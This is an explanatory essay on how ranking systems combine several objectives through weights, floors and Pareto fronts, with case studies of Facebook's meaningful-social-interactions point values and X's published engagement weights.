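# Who sets the weights when a ranking system combines several values

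## How several objectives become one ranking

A ranking system, or ranker, gives each item or person in a pool a score and sorts them by that score. Rankers determine which posts appear first in a social media feed, which products top a shop's search results, which patient comes first for a donated organ and which food pantry gets a surplus delivery. Most serve more than one purpose. The company behind a video service may want people to watch for a long time, to be glad afterwards that they did, and to avoid picking up false medical advice. An aim like these becomes an objective once someone finds a number to measure it. Objectives conflict, so the ranker needs a rule for trading one against another. The most common rule is to multiply each measure by a number, called its weight, and add up the results.

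Somebody has to choose the weights. Giving one objective ten times the weight of another does not show that it matters ten times as much, unless a good deal of further information is available. There are also some tradeoffs a sensible person might want that no choice of weights can produce.

### From candidates to a score

Much of the technical literature concerns recommender systems, which personalize content for feeds, shops and streaming services. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), drawing partly on their own experience at several large platforms. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough step called candidate generation narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that user.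 Machine-learning models then predict how likely the user is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each candidate. The ranker combines these predictions into one score, sorts the candidates by it and keeps the top ones. Many systems then re-rank these items by comparing them with one another, so that a single topic or source does not fill the feed.

In its simplest form the combination is a weighted sum:

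score = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight on that action. Suppose likes have weight 1 and comments weight 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Another post, with a 25% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a comment, scores 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27, so it ranks below the first even though the user is much more likely to like it. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for Pinterest's home feed, where a typical request has a pool of about 2,000 candidates. Turning several objectives into one score is called scalarization, and the weighted sum is the simplest way to do it.

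Records of behavior can show whether a prediction p is accurate, but not whether a weight w of 10 is correct. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 2% chance of a comment, about twenty of them should get one. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's weights, whose effects engineers can observe only by trying them on live traffic. The engineers set the weights, run an experiment, and see which metrics went up and which went down. Someone then decides whether the tradeoff was good. Zhou and colleagues report that this usually takes weeks to months, and that the people deciding can't clearly see what other tradeoffs were available.

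Ranking systems increasingly learn their weights instead of having people set them by hand. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this change at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Early industrial systems mostly used fixed ranking formulas, which engineers tuned by trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best (grid search). Kuaishou's newer method feeds the predictions, along with data about the user and the moment, into a small neural network that outputs the score directly. The company now runs it in a live-stream shopping service with 400 million daily users, where it raised purchases by 2.6%.

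The network still relies on weights, but they are in its training target instead of the scoring formula. For each objective, Xia and colleagues measure how often an item that got the response (a purchase, say, or a follow) outranks one that did not, and they train the network to maximize the sum of these measures. Every objective counts once in that sum, so the weights all equal one. Pinterest's new system also has a weighting built into its target. It picks a new pair of weights for every request, from 49 permitted pairs, but how much it favors one outcome over the other depends on a single number between 0 and 1 that staff set in a configuration file.

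The weighted sum also rarely determines the final order by itself. *MetaStrategy* (2026), a paper on ranking in online shopping, gives a simplified formula with three terms, for engagement, transactions and commercial value, whose weights vary with the request. The final list also depends on filters and on rules for mixing different kinds of supply, for diversity and for position.

### What a weight means

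A weight is an amount of score per unit of the quantity it multiplies, so it has no meaning without the unit. Suppose a video ranker adds expected watch time in seconds, with a weight of 0.01, to the probability of a like, with a weight of 1. A video with an expected watch time of 60 seconds and a 30% chance of a like gets 0.6 from watch time and 0.3 from likes. If an engineer then stores watch time in minutes and leaves the weight alone, the same video gets only 0.01 from watch time, and the ranking depends mostly on likes even though nobody's priorities have changed.

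Comparing the weights on different probabilities directly can be misleading, because the probabilities differ in range even though they share a unit. Comments are rarer than likes, for example, so a comment needs a large weight to contribute noticeably to the total. Twitter's engineers initially set the weights so that each weighted probability would, on average, add a near-equal amount to the score, according to documentation quoted on the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator*. A large weight set this way may reflect how rare an action is as much as how highly it is valued.

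Pinterest's figures show how far apart weight and influence can be. The production weights are 91.6 for saves and 9.1 for what the company calls P2P impressions, in which a user sees a post as a companion to a related one. A reader might conclude that saves matter ten times as much. Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the total score each term supplies. They held the weight on saves at 91.6 and raised the weight on P2P impressions from 1 to 30, and the share of the P2P term went from under 1% to nearly 50%. At that point its weight was still less than a third of the weight on saves, yet it supplied almost as much of the score as everything else together. (On an unchanged set of posts, thirty times the weight would lift a share of 1% only to about 23%, so the posts in the measurement presumably changed along with the weight, or the percentages are loose.)

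Even a term's share of the score is a rough guide to its influence. If every candidate has the same 30% chance of a like, the like term adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the order, however large its weight. A term's influence on the order depends on how much it varies among the candidates in a given pool.

Engineers in other fields meet the same difficulty. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares three methods of scalarization for a structural design problem in which a computer decides how to distribute material in a part. All three were sensitive to the range of the objectives, so the comparison begins by estimating each objective's range and rescaling it. Rescaling is sound practice for a feed too, but a feed's predictions change over time. At Pinterest, engineers frequently retrain the models that make the predictions,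 while the weights tend to stay the same for long periods. Zhou and colleagues warn that weights tuned to an earlier set of predictions become outdated. Retraining can therefore change a company's tradeoff between objectives even if nobody changes the weights.

Two systems with the same average weights can also behave differently. Pinterest's learned system varied its weights from request to request, with an average of 11.83 for P2P impressions. When the engineers instead applied the system's average weights to every request, saves fell by 0.24% compared with the old settings. With the learned system itself, saves rose by 0.12%. These effects are small, but they suggest that average weights alone could mislead someone auditing a personalized ranker.

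### Clicks are not values

People may want a feed to reflect values, such as being informative, kind or good for its users, but the terms in the sum mostly measure behavior. Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of user behaviors, arising in normal use, that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rely on behavior. A company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthier civic life, but it has no good way to connect any of these with the decision to show one user one post at one moment. Clicks and comments arrive immediately for every post, so the ranker uses them as proxies for the company's goals, which are harder to measure.

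Until 2012, YouTube's ranker favored the videos that users were most likely to click on, and video makers responded with lurid thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time. It may not have changed its mind about what a good video was, but it had found that clicks were a poor proxy for one. Changing the weight on "good videos" would not have helped while the ranker still used clicks to measure them.

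Watch time has faults of its own. Narayanan imagines a user who swipes past a doctor recommending a flu shot and lingers on an angry video that the user later regrets watching. Stray and colleagues point to a subtler problem with time spent on a page. If older people read more slowly, the measure will overstate their satisfaction, and a weight that is right on average will be wrong for a whole age group. Measures also become less reliable with use, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Once people know that a number has consequences, they work to raise it, as teachers do with test scores, and it no longer measures what it did before. Creators on a platform have every reason to raise their numbers in the same way.

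A weight on an action can therefore be high for reasons unrelated to the importance of any value. A comment may be thanks or abuse, so a heavy weight on comments does not necessarily mean that the company values conversation highly. An important value can also get a small weight. Suppose a company cares more about informativeness than about likes, but its informativeness score is little better than a guess. A competent engineer would give that score a small weight because a large one would mostly add noise, and an outsider reading the formula would wrongly conclude that the company did not care about informativeness.

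Surveys narrow the gap somewhat. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers to rate past recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of users answer, so companies train a model to predict what everyone else would have said and include the prediction in the score. The prediction is still a proxy, but a closer one. Stray and colleagues describe another approach, which Smitha Milli and colleagues used at Twitter. Milli's team treated the rarely used "see less often" button as a reliable sign that a user disliked a post. They then used a statistical model of how the various actions depend on one another to infer what a like, a share or a view was worth. This method derives the weights from data, but the researchers still had to decide to trust that particular button.

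### The Pareto front and the floor

An option can be discarded before anyone chooses weights if another option dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that remain form the Pareto front, where a gain on one objective means a loss on another. The front is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, a tutorial for engineers by Zheng and Wang, dates his *Manual of Political Economy* to 1906 and traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth's work of 1881.

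Discarding dominated options is uncontroversial as long as people agree on the objectives, but it seldom leaves only one option. The front may hold hundreds, and its definition doesn't rank them. In *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), dominance defines efficiency without preferences, but picking one point requires a preference, which may come from the operator's policy or from the user. According to *LLMs as Orchestrators* (2026), early work on recommenders typically combined the objectives into a weighted sum, while more recent work maps the tradeoffs first. Pinterest's engineers now do this for the people who choose its settings.

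A team can also pick a point without weights by setting a floor, which is a minimum level that one objective must reach while the ranker maximizes another. Engineers call this a constraint or guardrail. Product teams use floors to protect earlier decisions. In the process that Stray and colleagues describe, a team that has made a news feed more diverse may then set a numerical limit on how much any later change can reduce diversity. *LLMs as Orchestrators* presents a shopping recommender that treats fairness, coverage of sellers and exposure for new items as hard limits, whereas older systems subtract a penalty from the score.

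Floors are easier to state in public than weights, because people can argue about "at least one story in five from a local source" but not about "a weight of 0.3 on the locality score." But someone may set a floor that no available option can meet. A floor also gives no credit for exceeding it, so if two options tie on the main objective and both meet the floor, the rule ranks them equally even when one is much better on the protected objective.

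### Three posts

A small example shows why the choice between weights and floors matters. Three posts are candidates for the top of a feed. Each has a score between 0 and 1 for engagement and another for informativeness: A has (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.45, 0.45) and C has (0.1, 0.9). A might be gossip, B a decent news story and C a statistical bulletin.

B is on the Pareto front. A beats it on engagement but loses on informativeness, while C beats it on informativeness but loses on engagement. Many editors would put B first. The table gives the weighted sums for several pairs of weights, each pair adding up to 1.

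| Weight on engagement | Weight on informativeness | A | B | C | On top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.34 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A and C |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 | C |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | C |

B never comes first under any non-negative weights, provided at least one is above zero, so a finer search would not help. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, B scores 0.45(w₁ + w₂). The scores of A and C add up to w₁ + w₂, so their average is 0.5(w₁ + w₂), which is higher than B's score. At least one of A and C must score as high as that average, and therefore beats B. B, the balanced post, comes last when the weights are equal, even though a person would naturally choose equal weights to express balance.

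The ranking in the table also depends on the units. If the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 but informativeness is scored out of ten instead of out of one, A scores 0.93, B 1.67 and C 2.77, so C moves from last place to first.

On a chart of the posts with one objective on each axis, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the front bends inward. Using a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler in from the far corner until it touches a point, and it always touches A or C before B. Zheng and Wang warn that a weighted sum cannot reach every option on a front, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* reports numerical experiments in which weighted sums left gaps wherever the front was not convex.

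A floor avoids this difficulty. If the system requires informativeness of at least 0.4 and then maximizes engagement, A drops out and B beats C by 0.45 to 0.1. Any floor above 0.1 and up to 0.45 gives the same result. A floor above 0.45 and up to 0.9 selects C, and nothing qualifies above 0.9. Another remedy is to multiply the two scores instead of adding them, which gives B about 0.20 and the others 0.09 each. How to combine the scores is therefore a separate choice, and it can matter more than the numbers used.

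The weighted sum's rejection of B can be defended on the grounds that a feed chooses posts many times. If it shows A half the time and C half the time, engagement and informativeness both average 0.5, which is better than B on both counts. The weighted sum is therefore right to pass over B for someone who cares only about averages. If the minimum of 0.4 also applies to average informativeness rather than to each post, the best policy is to show A five times in eight and C three times in eight, with average engagement of 0.6. From there, each further 0.01 of average informativeness lowers average engagement by 0.01. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and it works as an implied weight.

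Whether averages are enough depends on how the results are distributed among users. If each reader gets a mix of gossip and news bulletins, that mix may suit them well. If half the readers get only gossip and the other half only bulletins, the averages are the same but no one gets the mix. For a medical warning or a place on a waiting list, treating one person well does not make up for treating another badly. Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023), in *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems*, found that most published work on balancing the qualities of recommendations aims at the user base as a whole, so its metrics are usually averages.

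### The decisions that come before the weights

Before anyone discusses weights, other people have already settled a lot, starting with which objectives to include. An objective they leave out has a weight of zero, and no one has to justify that. Stray and colleagues compiled about thirty values that bear on recommenders, from privacy and mental health to tradition and environmental sustainability. They drew on earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people from civil society, industry and universities. Nearly all the participants were based in the United States, which Stray and colleagues acknowledge as a bias. Actual systems and studies consider far fewer values. Jannach and Abdollahpouri sort the goals in the literature into five types: recommendation quality, the interests of different parties, short versus long time horizons, the user's experience of the interface, and engineering cost.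 Most of the work on quality that they survey balances accuracy, meaning how well the system predicts what users will find relevant, against exactly one other measure.

Product teams then typically choose the metrics for each value. Deciding that "diversity" means the number of distinct topics on a page, rather than the range of political opinion, probably shapes the feed more than later raising the weight on diversity from 0.2 to 0.3. The teams must also decide whether a metric applies to a single post, a whole page or an average over millions of users, which was enough to change the winner in the example of the three posts. Someone also has to decide how much of one value to give up for more of another. Zheng and Wang list this among the open challenges, because engineers want to improve other metrics at an acceptable loss of accuracy but have no clear rules for what is acceptable. According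 to Stray and colleagues, groups inside the company negotiate these trade-offs in practice.

The default setting deserves more attention than it gets. Where a platform lets users adjust their recommendations, many don't know that the controls exist or what they do, and most controls never attract more than a few percent of users. For everyone else, the default determines the tradeoff between values.

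Zheng and Wang end their tutorial by asking who the decision maker in a recommender system is, and suggest two answers, the end user and the developer. There are at least four ways to set the weights. Under designer fiat, the people who build or own the ranker choose them, and nobody else has a binding say. A slider lets each user change how much an objective counts in their own ranking. A deliberative panel is a group of people, often chosen by lot, who learn about the question, discuss it and give a judgment. A social choice rule is a fixed procedure, such as a vote, that turns many people's preferences into one collective decision or ranking.

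## Facebook's point values for meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would reorganize its News Feed, each user's personalized stream of posts, around a new measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Employees chose the weights in this measure and executives decided when to change them, so it is a case of designer fiat. The case is unusually well documented because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and journalists reported on them in detail.

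Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that staff feared users might eventually leave. Staff never established the cause of the decline, though they suspected that professionally made video was part of it.

### How staff arrived at the numbers

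Staff put the first version together in little more than a month, using surveys, experiments and a fair amount of judgment. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN, describes an internal note of December 21, 2017, whose writers asked how rigorous research could settle "what weight should go on a like vs a comment" in so short a time.

The surveys asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

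In the experiments, Facebook arranged for some posts to get slightly more likes and for others to get slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write after receiving a given amount of each kind of feedback. A high weight therefore meant, in part, that an interaction encouraged its recipient to keep posting. According to Metz, the note gave these final weights for the first half of 2018:

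| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for events (5 points for a reply to an invite and 30 for an RSVP), but the two accounts agree on the rest. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

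Suppose someone posts a photo of a new dog and gets 40 likes, 6 "love" reactions, 1 plain reshare and 4 significant comments, all from friends. If responses from friends count in full, the post earns 40 + 30 + 5 + 120 = 195 points, with more than 60% coming from the four comments. The same responses from strangers would earn 58.5 points. Suppose a political post in a group gets 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 15 significant comments from other members. It earns 10 + 100 + 450 = 560 points, or 280 after the group multiplier, so it scores higher than the dog photo even if all 15 comments are insults.

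These totals count past interactions, and Facebook used them to judge whether a change to the feed succeeded. To rank posts, the system had to predict the interactions they would get.

The research dealt mainly with what feedback means to the people who exchange it, but Facebook used the weights to decide what everyone else saw. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, by Litt, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan and found that meaningful interactions were those with an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A count of five words doesn't measure meaning very well, because a two-word message can have that impact and a long quarrel may not.

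### What happened after the launch

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform declined, as the company had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the News Feed was among the measures that rose during 2018.

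The same weights did not suit every country. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximizing MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had become worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They found the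 same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. An outside firm, Constella Intelligence, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43%, but the period it studied began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. The publisher data are stronger evidence that hostile discussion attracted attention, though they do not isolate the effect of the 2018 weights.

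### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: "love," "haha," "wow," "sad" and "angry." From 2017, it counted each as much as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping the like button and so signaled a stronger response. Facebook also often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt.

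Early on, one employee asked whether the weight would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content," in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces. A colleague replied that it was possible. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims.

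The weight of the angry reaction then changed as follows, with a like always worth 1:

| Period | "Angry" | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From fall 2020 | 0 | "love" raised to 2 |

Facebook took a long time to give the reactions different weights, partly for reasons of principle. In 2019 staff proposed reducing the weights of "angry," "haha" and "wow," which were all more common on toxic posts, while leaving "love" and "sad" at four. Senior managers would have had to accept that some emotions should count for more than others, and the company dropped the proposal at the last minute. Some employees had defended anger as a basic human emotion, and one noted that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. It is reasonable to worry about letting a company judge emotions, but weighting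 the reactions equally was also a judgment, because it made an angry face worth several likes even when the user meant it as a complaint.

Further research in 2020 showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero that fall. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report the sizes of these effects. Facebook also changed other weights around that time and stopped counting one-character comments, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. If the finding is right, though, the old setting was not on the Pareto front for these measures, because Facebook could reduce the harmful content without losing activity.

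Critics of the press coverage argued that it exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that a headline about "five points for anger" hid that "love" got five points too. Reason (2021) added that users clicked "love" about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. The critics are right that Facebook did not single out anger for a boost. However, sitewide totals are a poor guide to which posts rise, because angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post. A birth announcement with 1,000 love reactions and a false vaccine story with 1,000 angry ones would each get 5,000 points from them.

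Facebook also used penalties to push bad posts down, and in April 2019 it introduced one for posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. But scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a data scientist discovered in 2019 that a few posts scored as high as a billion. A penalty that halved such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

### Who could approve or block a change

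Engineers and data scientists proposed and tested weights, but they could not decide the important ones themselves. The clearest example is a term called "downstream MSI," which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were predicted to comment on it or share it. Researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares. In early tests, reducing the term for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020.

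Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In effect, this made the current level of MSI a floor. Staff could reduce false and divisive content as much as they liked, as long as engagement barely fell. Changing such a floor can matter more than changing any single weight, and it seems only Zuckerberg could do it.

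Departments that dealt with the outside world also had influence. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a note that a departing Facebook employee posted internally in late 2020, describes how the Public Policy team usually reviewed significant changes to ranking and often blocked those that could hurt powerful political actors. For example, the company vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations in July 2020 for fear of accusations of political bias. The note concerns algorithms in general, not the MSI weights, but communications staff did take part in the decision on the angry reaction. Metz quotes a document from the same month in which employees asked them whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable."

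The departing employee also doubted that reducing the downstream term was a good remedy, and gave a simplified formula for a post's value:

V = γ₁ (upstream + γ₂ · downstream)

Here "upstream" is the engagement expected from the person seeing the post, and "downstream" is the engagement expected from others later. An ordinary penalty lowers γ₁ for a suspect post, while the proposed remedy lowers γ₂. The employee argued that to limit harmful posts with the least loss of engagement, Facebook should penalize posts for being likely to cause harm rather than for being likely to spread. This reasoning is sound when the system can recognize harmful posts, but another data scientist had argued in 2019 for limiting reshares because harmful content often went viral before Facebook could catch it.

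### What Facebook told the public

Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that time spent and some measures of engagement would fall. In the official announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained that posts that prompted conversation would appear higher and that publishers might lose traffic, but he gave no weights. Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg also told investors that people who care about what they see are willing to see ads as well. The public heard less about the decline in comments and posts, which had worried staff. In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes," when they counted five times as much.

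After the leaks, a spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change," since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions on some users before launch. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff, defended the change as based on internal and external research on well-being. It also argued that polarization in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where Facebook was popular. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but the memo mostly does not address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the weights rewarded outrage on Facebook.

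Facebook's assurances about its priorities are harder to reconcile with the documents. In April 2021, it told the Senate in written answers that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content (Facebook, 2021). A year earlier, Zuckerberg had declined to accept a material loss of MSI to reduce false and divisive content. But later in 2021, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such subjects.

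Facebook did not publish its weights in 2021, often citing the fear that people would use them to manipulate the ranking. The company, which renamed itself Meta that year, now has a public page on how the Feed works. The page lists signals such as likes, comments, reshares and views, and describes how the system turns predictions into relevance scores, but it does not show whether a comment counts twice or thirty times as much as a like. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023.

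Without the point values, outsiders have to infer changes to them from their effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares users' reactions to news outlets with their reactions to restaurant chains, shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which a change aimed at news should not have affected. This comparison can show that reactions to news fell relative to the others, but not which weight changed.

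### Balancing value, noise and gaming

Facebook's staff had little theory to guide them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer one in a simple model with one user and two producers, each of whom has one item. One item is better, in the sense that the user would value it more on reflection. The ranker puts the item with the larger weighted sum of predicted behaviors first. Each behavior has three properties:

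- Value-faithfulness is the average gap between the prediction for the better item and the prediction for the worse one. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on good and bad items alike.
- Noisiness is the variance of the prediction, meaning how much it would differ if the model had learned from another sample of data. Behaviors with little past data tend to be noisier.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for a producer to increase the behavior without improving the item.

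The user does best when the better item comes first as often as possible. If VFⱼ is the faithfulness of behavior j and σⱼ² its variance, the best weights satisfy

wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

Suppose a comment distinguishes good items from bad ones three times as well as a like, but its prediction has six times the variance. The comment should then get half the weight of the like, even though it is the better sign of value.

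Milli and colleagues tested the formula on the six Facebook reactions (the like and five emoji), using data on about 70 million web addresses shared on the site. They had no direct measure of value, so they treated a "love" as a sign that the user valued the link and judged each of the other reactions by its correlation with "love." For each month of 2017, they ranked the most-viewed links using weights estimated from the month before. The formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow." Its rankings delivered more user value than Facebook's five-to-one weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. Its top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better news sources. The result on user value depends on the assumption about "love," which was used both to set the weights and to measure user value. The results on misinformation and source quality are more persuasive because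 they are based on ratings by fact-checkers and other experts.

The formula gives no reason to expect equal weights for Facebook's reactions. A weight of 5 for every emoji is right for users only if all five have the same ratio of faithfulness to variance, and the company's research on anger suggests that they did not. If people use a reaction more on worse posts, the model counts its absence in a post's favor, which amounts to penalizing posts that receive it. Facebook's 2019 demotion of posts with too many angry reactions follows the same logic, whereas a weight of zero ignores the reaction.

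The formula sets a demanding standard for comments, because thirty points are justified only if the ratio for a significant comment is thirty times the ratio for a like. Comments are probably harder to predict because they are rare, and a long comment may be hostile. Facebook's experiments could not supply this ratio because they measured how feedback encourages posting.

Comments are also easy to provoke. In the model, the effort a producer puts into increasing a behavior is proportional to the behavior's weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. If comments and likes were equally hard to manipulate, producers would put thirty times as much effort into comments. Both producers make the same effort, so neither rises in the ranking and all the effort is wasted. Producers are therefore better off when the ranker favors behaviors that are hard to game. Manipulation is least worthwhile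 at either extreme of noise, when the ranking is nearly random or when the predictions are so precise that a small manipulation cannot change the order.

In the model, gaming does not change which weights are best for users, because the two producers' efforts cancel out. This holds only if the effort leaves the items themselves unchanged. Milli and colleagues note that it would fail if producers' efforts improved their items. It would also fail if the efforts made them worse. The Polish party changed its items when, by its own account, it made most of its posts negative. In such a case users have their own reason to want less weight on comments, however well comments once predicted what people valued.

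## X's published weights

The designers of X, formerly Twitter, set its weights themselves, as Facebook's do. But X published its weights in March 2023 and again in August 2026. Its case helps show how much of the trouble with Facebook's weights came from secrecy, and how much remains when the weights are public.

### Three rounds of disclosure

At the end of March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, including a list of weights, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 27 times as much. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, an essay on a later release, gives more extreme weights from 2023: 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and about −369 for a report. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* uses the example of a tweet with a 20% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and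 a 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with. The like adds 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.675. At a weight of 75, the reply that the author engages with adds 0.75, so the least likely of the three events contributes the most.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* praises two things about the list. Twitter did not appear to reward posts merely because people paused over them while scrolling. Rewarding those pauses would favor content people can't help staring at. Twitter also gave negative feedback a large weight, so users could improve their own feeds by marking what they disliked.

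Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) were more critical. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that Twitter had left out the data, many parameters and the "model weights," which are the numbers a neural network learns in training and uses to predict what a user will do. These differ from the weights that combine the predictions into a score. Without the model weights, outsiders knew how heavily the score weighted a predicted reply but not which posts the system expected people to reply to. Twitter was also restricting researchers' access to its data at the time, and the title of CSMaP's *Twitter's transparency theater* refers to the combination of this restriction and the incomplete release.

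In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranker built around technology from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes documentation saying that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." Musk promised an update every four weeks, with developer notes. In *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that a partial release would settle much, since it left Grok's role in choosing posts unclear.

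A larger release followed on May 15. According to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), it added a trained model and a single program for running the two main stages, retrieval and ranking. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the new files still contained the weighted sum tuned by engineers, which its author had assumed was gone. The sum covered 22 actions, but X had not published the file containing the weights. Readers could run a version of the model but could not see how X weighted a like against a reply or a report, so in this respect X disclosed less than it had in 2023.

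On July 15 Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he also promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched the public code. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that his earlier offers of transparency fell short.

The August 13 release covered only the code for the For You feed, which users see by default. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the parameters for weighting different signals. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights. The table compares them with the values reported for early December, which are less well documented. A dash means no December figure is available.

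| Predicted action | August 13, 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | — |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Quote | 5 | — |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | — |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 | — |
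| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

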